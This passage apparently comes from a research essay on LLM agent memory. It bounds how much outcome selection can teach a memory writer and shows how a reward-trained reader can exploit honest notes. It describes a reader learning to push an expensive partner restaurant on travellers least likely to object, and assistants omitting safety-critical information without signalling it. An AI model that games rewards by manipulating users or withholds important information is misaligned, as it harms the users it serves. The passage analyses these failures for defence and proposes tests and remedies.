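Later research describes related feedback in other settings. Perdomo and colleagues' work on performative prediction covers the mathematics of models that change their own data. In memory systems, selection can also act on individual entries. *MEMOIR* (2026) revises the importance of memories according to how runs turned out. Its ethics statement warns that biased or harmful memories may become more likely to be retrieved if they keep appearing in successful runs. *Memory Contagion* (2026) studies how stored experiences can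 spread an evaluator's bias from one episode to later ones.

### At most six bits from 64 checkpoints

Information theory limits how much a single choice can pass on. Suppose developers train $n$ writers without using any outcomes $O$, then use the outcomes to choose writer number $K$. Once the candidates exist, the outcomes can affect the released writer only through $K$, so

$$I(O;\ \text{released writer} \mid \text{candidates}) \;\le\; H(K) \;\le\; \log_2 n$$

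Here $I$ is the information the released writer carries about the outcomes, and $H(K)$ is the uncertainty about which writer will be selected. For 64 candidates the limit is 6 bits. The first step uses the data processing inequality, by which processing cannot add information about a source. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) applies it to memory, where a compressed note can't contain more information about a future answer than the original text.

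By comparison, a writer trained directly on 10,000 dinners, each rated good or bad, could in principle absorb up to 10,000 bits. Six bits of selection are enough to pick out a trait that some candidate already has, but not to build an elaborate strategy from nothing. If each writer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of having some trait, the chance that the winner has it is at most 64 in a million. If each writer's chance is one in 64, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has the trait, and such a candidate will probably win if the trait greatly improves bookings.

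Repeated selection adds up when each round starts from the previous winner, because each round can build on the advantage already gained. Ten rounds of 64 candidates each, or 640 in total, can pass on up to 60 bits. A single round would need about $10^{18}$ candidates to match that. The bits do not accumulate if developers start from scratch every time.

Population-based training can pass on more information per round because each round involves several choices. With 20 learners, choosing four to copy and four to replace can carry up to about 23 bits. Developers also pass on information when they see task results and then change the prompt, the data or the weights in the fidelity score.

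Developers can choose among memory writers using held-out fidelity tests, then use task results only to accept or reject the winner. Each accept-or-reject decision passes on at most one bit of information about task results, which keeps the total low.

### A reader can exploit honest notes

Even if developers remove every route by which task reward can influence the writer, it can still influence the reader. Developers usually want the reader to learn from outcomes, and it may learn to use accurate notes in ways that nobody intended.

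*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a reader that cannot see the history has to average over every history that could have produced the same note. A reader trained on outcomes can therefore learn what people whose notes contain a certain phrase tend to accept.

Suppose half of all travellers have the accurate note "usually takes the first option offered". The reader gets a reward of 1 when a traveller accepts an expensive partner restaurant, and an average of 0.6 when it recommends the restaurant that suits the traveller best. Travellers with the note accept the partner restaurant 80% of the time, and the others accept it 40% of the time. If the reader offers the partner restaurant only to travellers with the note, its average reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for always recommending the best match. Training therefore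 favours giving the worse recommendation to the travellers least likely to object. The writer's notes and fidelity scores have not changed, and it still gets no reward from bookings.

Readers adapt to the notes they receive. The decision step in the loan experiment did so, although the writing step was also learning. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) describes ReSum, a web-search agent trained to reason from summaries. This training is useful, but it gives ReSum the same opportunity to learn patterns in the summaries.

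Even without such training, an honest note can lead the model that reads it to leave out important information. Cahyono gave assistants the stored preference "Prefers short, simple answers" and asked everyday questions with hidden risks, such as where to put a generator. The share of answers that left out critical information rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across the five models tested, 78% to 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A separate reader test found little change in people's likely decisions, so the practical harm is less certain than the loss of information. If users rate short answers highly, training on those ratings would reinforce the omissions.

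One of Cahyono's remedies was to have the assistant list the essential points before it saw the user's profile, then simplify the answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than telling the assistant not to omit anything important. The remedy changes how the assistant answers without changing the note, which is appropriate when the note is accurate.

An audit of the notes would find no fault in any of these cases, so developers also have to test the reader to detect this kind of steering. They can run the loan experiment's swap test on the reader before and after training on outcomes, using pairs of notes that differ only in a phrase such as "usually takes the first option offered".
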